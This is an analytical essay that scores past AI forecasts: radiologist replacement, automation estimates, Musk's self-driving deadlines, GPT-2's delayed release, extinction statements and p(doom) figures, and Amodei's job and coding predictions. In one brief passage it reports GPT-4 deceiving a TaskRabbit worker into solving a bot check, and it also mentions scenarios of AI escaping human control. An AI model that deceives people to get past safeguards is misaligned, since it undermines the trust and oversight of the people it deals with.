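Radiologists' productivity has risen by that much before. In the early 2000s hospitals switched from film to digital images, which made radiologists at Vancouver General 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more on CT. Nobody laid off radiologists, and doctors ordered more scans because the results came back sooner. Imaging per insured American patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. Caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the growing demand to an older population, wider insurance coverage and AI tools that make scans cheaper and faster.

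Software has also saved less work in hospitals than its test scores suggested. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a model processes images from a hospital that didn't supply its training data, where the scanners and record-keeping differ. Among models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

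Doctors already had experience with a simpler kind of software, which marks suspicious spots on mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid $7 extra for each screening that used it. By 2010 about 74% of mammograms went through such software. Yet clinics that adopted it did 20% more biopsies and didn't find more cancer. In one trial, specialists who used the software caught barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without it caught 68%. The specialists using it seem to have assumed that unmarked films were clean. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

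Regulation and insurance also make it harder to replace radiologists with software. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. The FDA sets much stricter requirements for software that works alone than for software that assists a physician, because a hidden fault could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. Malpractice insurers commonly refuse to cover diagnoses that no physician has reviewed, and one has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion".

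Because of rules like these, the number of radiologists is poor evidence of what the software can do. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals: "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." The article, which comes from a vendor of tools that assist radiologists, disputes this. But if Katz is even partly right, some radiologists have jobs because of a payment rule that the federal government could change.

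Gans is more optimistic. He argues that if radiologists were the canary in the coal mine, the fact that they still have jobs should make us more confident about other jobs. It should, but only a little, because radiologists are protected by medical licensing and insurers in a way that programmers, translators and call-center staff are not.

In remarks that radiologists criticized in 2026, Dario Amodei said that "the most highly technical part of the job has gone away" and that radiologists now walk patients through their scans. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty*, the neuroradiologist Ben White replied that Amodei had "set a new record" for how quickly someone can be wrong about radiology. White has the stronger case, because radiologists still read the scans and Medicare won't pay unless they do.

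### What Hinton says about it now

In May 2025 Hinton told Lohr by email that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he hadn't made clear that he meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to do most image interpretation in a few years, making radiologists more efficient and accurate.

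AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* treats this as an admission of error. Hinton does concede that he got the date wrong, but he also reinterprets his prediction as a claim about images. That reading fits "Deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", but not "People should stop training radiologists now" or his comparison to a coyote with no ground under him. His new forecast also changes more than the date, because in 2016 he predicted that AI would replace radiologists and in 2025 that it would help them. The experts Tetlock studied also blamed bad timing, and in Hinton's case the excuse may yet prove true.

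MRI Questions says Hinton "substantially modified his view" within months of the 2016 talk, after learning what else radiologists do, but gives no supporting quotation. If he did, the correction got much less attention than his remark comparing radiologists to a coyote.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Three years before Hinton's talk about one occupation, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, tried to predict the effects of automation on every occupation. Their 2013 paper, *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of "computerisation". That figure became probably the most quoted number in the debate about automation.

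They began with 702 occupations, each described in a US government database of what workers do. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers hand-labeled the 70 they felt surest about. Each occupation got a single yes or no, based on whether they thought state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do its tasks.

Next they picked nine features that they thought made work hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They trained a statistical model to predict the 70 labels from these features, then used it to give each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, from 0 to 1. Telemarketers got 0.99 and truck drivers 0.79. Physicians and surgeons, a category that includes radiologists, got 0.004, nearly the opposite of Hinton's forecast.

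Frey and Osborne called occupations with a probability above 0.7 "high risk", and 47% of American workers were in them. The 47% is the share of people working in occupations that the model rated as similar to the ones workshop participants had marked as automatable. It is not the share of jobs that would disappear, or the average probability of automation.

The date was vague too. These were jobs that computers could potentially do over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which means by some time between 2023 and 2033. The paper also contains a sentence that hardly anyone repeated: "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." It forecast what computers would be able to do and left out wages, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer automates a job.

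The press reported the 47% figure as a forecast of job losses, often as a prediction that half of all jobs would go. In 2015 Andrew Haldane, then chief economist of the Bank of England, used similar reasoning to estimate that 80 million American jobs were at risk, and newspapers reported his estimate in much the same way. Read as a forecast of job losses within ten years, the 47% figure was entirely wrong, because the number of Americans with jobs rose from about 144 million in 2013 to about 161 million in 2023. It could still prove right as a claim about what machines could do by 2033.

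Economists also criticized the method. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, used survey data on what individual workers do, because two people with the same job title often do different tasks. Most jobs included some tasks that were hard to automate, and the share at high risk fell from 47% to about 9%. Radiology also shows that a machine can take over a large part of a job and leave the worker employed. But the 9% estimate depends on the same 70 hand-made labels as the 47% estimate, so if the workshop was wrong about what computers would learn to do, both figures are wrong.

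The workshop had trouble on that point. Frey and Osborne's model gave writers and software developers each about a 0.04 probability of automation, because their work takes originality. Within about a decade, language models could write and program, while truck drivers still had their jobs.

In 2018 Frey and Osborne wrote that people had taken their study to imply an "employment apocalypse", which they had neither intended nor suggested. Strictly speaking, this is a reinterpretation, but unlike Hinton's, it matches what they originally published. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), they conceded that AI had made progress on creative and social tasks that they had once treated as barriers, but they still expected work that depends on meeting people face to face to resist automation. Some people continued to infer what workers will lose directly from what machines can do, as Altman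 did in his 2021 essay on shifting taxes from labor to capital.

### Musk's five years

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, started warning about AI in public in 2014. *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018) quotes his two most famous lines, neither of which has a date. He likened work on AI to "summoning the demon" and called AI a greater danger than nuclear weapons.

In November 2014 a comment by Musk appeared on the website Edge and soon disappeared. He wrote that AI was progressing extremely fast and that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", with "10 years at most". He said he wasn't referring to narrow AI and that this was "not a case of crying wolf". A spokesperson said he had sent the comment by email and hadn't meant it for publication. That is a reason to judge the wording less strictly, but if anything it makes the comment better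 evidence of what he believed.

The deadlines passed in November 2019 and November 2024. Musk never said what would count as "seriously dangerous", but in 2014 he was clearly talking about machines with general intelligence, and on that reading the warning failed on both dates. By 2024 people had used AI for fraud and fake videos, but those harms fall far short of the danger he described. A sympathetic reader could say he predicted only a "risk", which no outcome can refute.

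Musk didn't withdraw the prediction. In July 2020 he told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, though this didn't mean that "everything goes to hell", only that "things get unstable or weird". That moved the date to mid-2025 and made the predicted consequence much milder. By then AI beat most people at many kinds of exam, but it still wasn't vastly smarter than humans in general. In May 2022 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2029, which can't be judged yet.

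### Always next year

Musk's predictions about his own cars are easier to score, because anyone can check whether a car has a driver. He has also made many of them.

| Musk said it in | Claim | Deadline | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | December 2017 | 24 |
| June 2016 | Complete autonomy, again | June 2018 | 24 |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | 14 |
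| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | 20 |
| July 2020 | Basic functions for driving anywhere unaided | End of 2020 | 5 |
| January 2021 | Car drives itself more reliably than a person | End of 2021 | 11 |
| January 2022 | Full self-driving, safer than a person | End of 2022 | 11 |

Tesla met none of these. When each date arrived, the company was still telling customers to watch the road and be ready to take over. The million robotaxis were a forecast about adoption and most of the other claims were about capability, but all of them required a car that needs no supervision.

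Between the first row and the last, 73 months went by and the deadline moved 60 months. So for every year that passed, Musk's date slipped by about ten months. A forecaster who got it right the first time would have a slip of zero, and one who always said "two years from now" would have a slip of twelve. (Extend the line and the promise meets the calendar in early 2027, but a line through two points doesn't deserve much trust.)

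Musk has partly admitted this. In July 2021 he wrote that he hadn't expected self-driving to be so hard, which is close to a retraction, but six months later he set another one-year deadline. In 2023 he called himself "the boy who cried FSD" (Tesla's Full Self-Driving software) while predicting success by the end of the year.

The most exact promise came later, when Musk named June 22, 2025 as the day Tesla taxis would run in Austin with nobody in the car. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* records that the service opened that day, but with Tesla staff on board to intervene. (That list should be read with care, since it also counts against Marvin Minsky the *Life* magazine quotation that he said was invented.) Musk announced the first Austin rides without a monitor in January 2026, eight years after his original deadline.

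By then Waymo, a sister company of Google, was already running driverless taxis in Phoenix, where it had opened its service to the public in October 2020. In late 2026 its cars carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. The technology did arrive, if somewhat late, but Waymo started with a few mapped areas and added cities one at a time, using laser sensors that Musk had dismissed as a crutch. In 2015 Musk said that a car able to drive itself anywhere a person could was two years away, and no company sells one yet.

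### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because of his fears about AI, and left its board in 2018. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue any piece of text for several paragraphs. It said it would not release the full version "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and published a model less than a tenth of the size instead.

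OpenAI feared that people could use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. Its evidence was mostly the model's own output, which was far more fluent than that of earlier software. It had no cases of misuse, because nobody else had the model. OpenAI's statement was more modest than the headlines that the model was "too dangerous to release". The company called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

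OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on November 5. By then, a Cornell survey had found that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI said it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". There was also little point in withholding the model, because two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing time.

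OpenAI had said that people could misuse the model, not that they would by November, so the uneventful release did not prove, as critics claimed, that the alarm had been hype. OpenAI also changed course after collecting and publishing evidence, which most forecasters in this period did not do. Still, the evidence was mixed. Two of the findings, that the model's text was convincing and that detection was unreliable, supported the original worry. OpenAI released the model anyway because the harm hadn't appeared and others could build it. The spam and machine-written fake news sites did come a few years later, with much stronger models that companies offered to the public from the start.

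## The extinction warnings of 2023 and 2024 and the probabilities given

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, then published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't agree quickly.

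The letter gives no probability or date for anything, though people often remember it as a prophecy of doom. Its most alarming lines are questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The nearest thing to a forecast is a passing mention of "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause", which is too vague to score. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) goes a little further. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that competes with the best people at almost any task, is possible "and sooner than many expected", but acknowledges that this might be wrong.

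The signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton. Two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, were among the first 1,100 or so names (Fortune, 2023). The Decoder found three researchers from Google's DeepMind on the early list but nobody from OpenAI. It also found Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, so the signatories didn't all agree on how capable the technology was. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

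The second statement came on May 30 from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. It was a single sentence, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority for the whole world, as pandemics and nuclear war are. This time the heads of the leading labs signed. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton and Bengio as signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

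That sentence predicts even less than the letter does. It implies that the risk is above zero and worth a lot of effort, which someone who put the risk at 1% could accept as easily as someone who put it at 90%. No future event could prove it wrong. It was deliberately short, and a longer statement would have given people more to disagree with. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim was to open up discussion and make it widely known how many experts took the danger seriously.

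### What the signatories' companies did next

The labs did not pause. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that the work was "still charging ahead". Altman had said in April that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, but Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4. Anthony Aguirre, who organized the letter, told Axios that a British summit was now the best hope for "slowing down" AI, a milder goal than a pause. He also hoped Congress would pass a law in 2024, but it didn't.

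Musk registered an AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed the letter. He announced it in July and released its first model in November. Stability AI, whose chief executive had also signed, released a language model in April. Both models were weaker than GPT-4, so neither broke the letter's terms, though starting an AI lab seems inconsistent with supporting a pause. Two of xAI's co-founders also signed the extinction statement.

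Amodei's company, Anthropic, grew fastest through outside investment. In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in it. Gizmodo (2023) listed the deal among the signs that the pause had been "more like a firing gun".

None of this proves that the warnings were marketing, as critics claimed, because the extinction statement didn't ask anyone to stop. A developer who thinks that rivals will build dangerous AI anyway can believe in the danger and still want to build it first and more carefully. The Future of Life Institute itself thought the labs would like a pause but felt "competitive pressure" to go on. It is unclear whether another careful lab lowers the risk or just speeds up the race, and the companies' conduct since then gives some reason to worry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the same institute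 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The institute isn't neutral about pauses, but the companies had set those conditions themselves, so abandoning them is more worrying than ignoring a letter someone else wrote.

### Ten percent of what, and by when?

Neither statement included a probability, but reporters soon began asking for one. A person's "p(doom)" is their stated chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. These are the best-known estimates from 2023 and 2024.

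| Speaker | When | Chance | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2024 | More than 50% | The "existential threat" | None |
| Hinton | December 2024 | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Bengio | July 2023 | About 20% | "It turns out catastrophic" | None |
| Amodei | July 2023 | "Maybe 10% or 20%" | "This will go wrong" | None |
| Amodei | October 2023 | 10% to 25% | Catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | None |
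| Musk | March 2024 | About 10% or 20% | AI ends humanity | None |
| Yudkowsky | By July 2023 | Above 95% | Everyone dies, if someone builds superhuman AI under current conditions | None |
| LeCun | By 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | None |

Only one of the eight forecasts has a deadline. In a BBC radio interview reported by NDTV, Hinton spoke of the next three decades, so that forecast stays open until 2054. NDTV called it an increase on his earlier 10%, but when the interviewer asked whether he had changed his mind, Hinton answered "Not really", then said the odds had gone up "if anything".

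Hinton's two figures for 2024 differ because the higher one is his own reading of the evidence, while the lower one makes allowance for colleagues he respects who are less worried. The higher figure appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Either figure is reasonable to report, but a critic who compares his own estimate from one year with his adjusted estimate from another will wrongly conclude that he changed his mind.

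Bengio explained his 20% estimate as a combination of three probabilities. He put the chance that AI reaches human level within a decade at 50%, the chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale at more than 50%, and the chance of failing to hold off such attacks at about 50%. If all three were 50%, the result would be 12.5%, so the second must be about 80% to give 20%. Someone else could also reach 20% with different estimates for all three.

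Amodei's two figures are close to Hinton's and Musk's, and journalists often list them together as if the three men agreed. But he was talking about a much broader event. When he gave the October figure, which the technology newsletter Newcomer quotes, he was counting misuse by people and governments as well as AI that escapes control. If an engineered virus killed 100 million people, Amodei could fairly claim that his catastrophe had happened, while Hinton's extinction forecast would still be open. Amodei's July figure is looser still. Oreskovic (2023), in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, quotes him as guessing first that "things will go really well", and he never said what going wrong would involve. (He repeated the 25% in September 2025.)

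Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, gave two estimates in 2023 that show how much the choice of event matters. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period. A reporter could accurately report either number as his p(doom).

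Yudkowsky's 95% differs from the other figures because it is conditional on someone building superhuman AI. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he wrote that if anyone did so under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Someone who accepts his 95% but sees only an even chance of anyone building such AI would put the overall risk at about 48%. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares object to single p(doom) figures because they don't show why a person thinks disaster is likely. They argue that a person may think the world can't prevent it, or that the world can but won't, and that only the first is a reason to give up. They also deny that Yudkowsky is 99.999% sure, a figure Hinton had attributed to him.

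Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was at the other end, with an estimate below 0.01%. He considered AI less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he has also said that any number is a wild guess. That is a fair criticism of every estimate in the table, but it applies to very small numbers too. Putting the risk below 0.01% takes more confidence than putting it at 10%, and his critics are right to ask what that confidence is based on.

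### The AI Impacts survey

The usual source for what the field as a whole believes, rather than just its famous figures, is a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts worded the question about danger in several ways and gave each version to a randomly chosen group.

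| What the question was about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming that machines come to outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

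The median is the middle answer, and the mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Writers can therefore accurately report that the typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk, that the average estimate is 16%, or that about half of the researchers put the risk at 10% or more.

The third row gives reason to doubt the exact figures. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the people asked the narrower question gave a mean answer about 3 points higher, a gap larger than chance would normally produce with groups this large. The phrase "inability to control" probably brought a vivid story to mind. The same survey's results on timing are even stranger. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but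 didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116.

People without technical training can be swayed far more. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risks from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on whether the question came with examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are used to small numbers, so their answers may vary less, but nobody has shown that such examples don't affect them.

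The results also depend on who answers. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the organizers asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk a slightly altered version of the first question, and the median answer before the talks was about 50%. People who come to such an event are already worried. Selection among AI researchers works in the other direction, since those who think the work may kill everyone have a reason to do something else. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) adds that many machine learning experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety.

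Between the previous survey, in 2022, and this one, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and researchers moved their date for machines outdoing people at every task 13 years closer. Their median answers on extinction didn't change. If they believed that safety research needs time, they should have become more worried. Many of them seem to have given 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", an answer that doesn't depend much on recent developments.

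### What three quiet years count for

By December 2026, AI had caused no catastrophe of the kind in these forecasts. How much this counts against the pessimists depends on how much risk they had predicted for the years up to then.

The low end of Hinton's range is a 10% chance of extinction over thirty years. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk *h* satisfies (1 − *h*)³⁰ = 0.9, so *h* is about 0.35%. The chance of surviving the first three years is then 0.9965³, or about 99%, compared with 100% if there is no risk. Surviving those years is therefore hardly evidence for either forecast over the other. Someone who began by thinking the two forecasts equally likely should now give the 10% forecast a 49.7% chance of being right.

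Nobody in the table forecast a 50% chance of extinction within three years, but suppose someone had. That forecast would have implied a 50% chance of survival, compared with 100% for a forecast of no risk, so three years of survival would halve its odds against the no-risk forecast. Someone who started out thinking the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now give the first a probability of one in three.

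Waiting longer won't settle the matter either, because quiet years can hardly refute a small probability of a huge event. If all thirty years pass quietly, the odds that the 10% forecast was right, rather than a forecast of zero, fall by only a tenth, and its Brier score is 0.01, where 0 is perfect. Sceptics can't claim victory yet, since even a 95% risk spread evenly over thirty years would leave a 74% chance of three quiet ones.

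Assuming a constant yearly risk is a simplification that probably favours the sceptics, because most people who give high probabilities expect the danger to come with AI much more capable than today's. Christiano's ten years start only when AI can make human labor obsolete, which it can't yet do. On his view, the years since 2023 were always going to be fairly safe, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence about the later years he was worried about.

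### Nobody would be here to notice

A more radical objection to counting quiet years is that survival is no evidence about the risk. If AI had killed everyone, nobody would be around to look at the record. Anyone who does look will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was tiny or enormous.

The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad is the usual reply to the claim that survival isn't evidence because survivors couldn't have observed anything else. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed any other result, but should still treat it as evidence that the marksmen meant to miss, because survival is much more likely if they did. Philosophers still argue over whether the same reasoning applies to the survival of a whole species. The dispute makes almost no difference to the 10% forecast, since the years survived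 so far cut its odds by 1% if survival counts as evidence and not at all if it doesn't. It matters more for the 50% forecast.

The objection also applies only to disasters that leave no witnesses. Many people would live to see a catastrophe that killed ten million, or one that left humanity alive but powerless, so Amodei's forecast, unlike Musk's, can be checked in the ordinary way.

For the same reason, smaller events are the best evidence available. The Future of Life Institute pointed in its FAQs to a 2022 experiment in which researchers got a drug-discovery model to propose new biochemical weapons, and to a test in which GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Neither harmed anyone, but they are the sort of thing one would expect to see early on if the warnings about what AI can do were right.

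Predictions about the steps along the way are easier to check because they come with dates. In July 2023 Amodei said that "in a couple years" people would be able to do "very bad things" with AI models that they couldn't have done without them, because of the models' progress in science, engineering and biology. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic training to make biological or similar weapons. That is close to what he predicted, and on time. But his own company made the assessment, and it did not establish that the model could give such help.

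How reassuring the lack of disasters is depends on how someone expects AI to become dangerous. Someone who expects accidents to grow steadily from small to large should lower their estimate of the risk with every year that passes without a serious one. Yudkowsky has long expected a sudden jump in ability with little warning, so the absence of warnings is almost no evidence against his theory. That makes the theory harder to test, which is a weakness, but it doesn't make it false. Near misses are also easy to cite selectively, as Tetlock's experts did, so forecasters should say in advance which incidents would change their minds, and in which direction.

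### A bet on the end of the world

Yudkowsky did once bet on a date. In January 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan, one of Tetlock's critics, that AI outside human control would end the world by January 1, 2030. Yudkowsky couldn't collect if the world ended, so Caplan paid him $100 up front (Caplan 2017). The bet is still open, and Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if any "biological humans" are still living on the Earth's surface at the start of 2030.

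Yudkowsky could have taken the bet without believing that the world had at least an even chance of ending by 2030, because he has the use of the money for 13 years. If he earned no interest, he would break even at a 50% chance of doom. If he could earn 2% a year above inflation, he would break even at a 35% chance, and at 5.5% he would break even with no chance of doom at all. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner commented that without the publicity it was "really just a loan".

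Yudkowsky's own explanation makes the bet even weaker evidence of a forecast. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, including one that Google's AlphaGo program would lose its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, while Caplan kept winning his. So he proposed, half-jokingly, to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He wrote that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", though he acknowledged that people might draw conclusions from 2030 being the most he felt he could ask for. Critics who quote the bet as his forecast for 2030 omit this explanation.

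A reader who commented on Caplan's post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000 if someone built superintelligent AI without solving the safety problem and the world survived. This bet would be more informative because it separates whether such AI is deadly from when it will come. Someone would have to be confident that it is deadly to accept odds of a hundred to one.

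Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, announced a second bet on the 2017 terms, with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if people are still here in 2030. Repaying double in under four years amounts to interest of at least 19% a year above inflation, so the loan is a bad deal for anyone who expects to repay it. Someone who could borrow elsewhere at 5% above inflation would have to believe there was about a 40% chance of the world ending to accept. Colbourn's bet is therefore much better evidence of what he believes than Yudkowsky's was, though $250 is a small stake.

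Caplan also argues that people who took doom seriously would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and he has never met one who said they were. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who gives high odds and a near date. It doesn't apply to Hinton, because a 20% risk over thirty years is about 0.7% a year, which would only lower the effective interest rate on a 6% loan to a little over 5% for a borrower who believed in it.

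## Forecasts of job loss and AI-written code, 2025 to early 2026

Amodei's estimates of catastrophe had no deadline, but in 2025 he gave timeframes for two forecasts about work. In late May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported the better known one, his warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% "in the next one to five years". That period ends in May 2030, so the forecast is still open.

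That sentence is Axios' paraphrase, though people often quote it as Amodei's. The closest he came in his own words was a scenario with a cure for cancer, 10% economic growth and "20% of people" out of work. Axios called this "one very possible scenario", and Amodei gave no probability for it. He also said companies would go from using AI to help their staff to using it to do the job in "as little as a couple of years or less", but "as little as" gives a minimum time and so sets no deadline.

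The forecast loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs and the forecast unemployment rate of 10% to 20% don't match well. The US labor force was about 170 million and unemployment was 4.2%, so a rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more people out of work, and 20% about 27 million. Reason (2025) quotes an estimate that losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal "only about six weeks of normal labor-market churn". If churn means everyone who quits or loses a job, about 5 million Americans a month, six weeks of it is about 7 million jobs. Even if none of those people found other work, unemployment would reach only about 8%. It would reach Amodei's range only if many experienced workers or people outside offices also lost their jobs.

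Reason's comparison with churn makes the loss sound trivial, which it wouldn't be. In an ordinary month, most people who leave a job go to another, and someone else fills the one they left. Employers cut nearly 9 million jobs, net, in the recession that began in 2007. That is also less than two months of churn, yet unemployment reached 10%.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, had found no rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI relative to other workers. This counts against the early end of Amodei's range but is little evidence about 2030.

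### From "wipe out" to "disrupt"

Reporters began dropping details from the forecast at once. Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, shortened "one to five years" to "within five years", which kept the same final date. In November 2025 CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* said Amodei believed AI could wipe out the jobs and "spike unemployment within the next five years", but gave no unemployment figure. On camera he was milder, saying that "without intervention" he found it hard to imagine that there wouldn't be "some significant job impact". Quartz then reported the same interview as a claim that AI "will erase half" of these jobs, and Briefly's *Stop calling it inevitable* describes "more than half" as at risk.

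In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years", according to extracts in a later edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He had changed "could" to "will", which is firmer, but also "wipe out" to "disrupt", which is much weaker. A job is arguably disrupted if the person doing it spends the day differently, so this version could come true without any layoffs. The "will" also fits badly with the essay's opening, where Amodei (2026) told readers that nothing in the essay was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

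*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) misquoted Amodei, changing "disrupt" back to the earlier verb and reporting a prediction that the jobs "will be eliminated". But this was perhaps a fair guess at what he thought. A few weeks later, he said in an interview that he expected demand for software engineers to fall by 90% eventually. So "disrupt" looks more like a loose word for his old forecast than a retraction.

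Counted from January 2026, the five years end in January 2031. The outer deadline had moved eight months later, the same amount of time that had passed since the Axios interview. Two statements are too few to establish a habit of moving the deadline, but the fair date for judging the forecast is the original one, May 2030.

Articles also tended to drop the words "entry-level". *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) kept them in the text but not in the headline, a milder omission than the one in Rogelberg's article.

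### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei's other forecast had much earlier deadlines. In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interviewer asked him whether AI would help people do more or leave everyone on the sofa living on a basic income. He answered with the example of programming. Of a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, he said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." In twelve months, he said, AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026.

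*Entrepreneur* reported the "may" as "will". Kahn later gave the first deadline as six to nine months, which is longer than Amodei gave in the transcript.

He said a person would still have to decide what the program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure, and that as long as this was so, AI would make programmers more productive. He didn't predict that programmers would be out of work by then, though he expected AI to take over "all those little islands" of human work eventually. But he had just said that he had "a fair amount of concern" about jobs, so listeners could understandably have heard a forecast of layoffs. Fortune (2025) reported that the prediction "could kill thousands of jobs".

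Amodei also never said whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, which is the natural reading, the forecast failed badly. In early September 2025, The Information's *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but better sources also suggest that the forecast failed. Kahn put the share at 20% to 40% in most businesses in January 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports a survey of 1,149 technology professionals whose average estimate for 2025 was 42%, including code that AI had only "significantly assisted".

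A more charitable reading is that he meant code written at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025), whose author works on AI safety, drew on public statements and private conversations with employees. It estimated that AI had written about 50% of the lines added to the shared code that Anthropic's staff use or its customers run, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. If all useful code is counted, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away, the company-wide share was probably nearer 90% than 50%.

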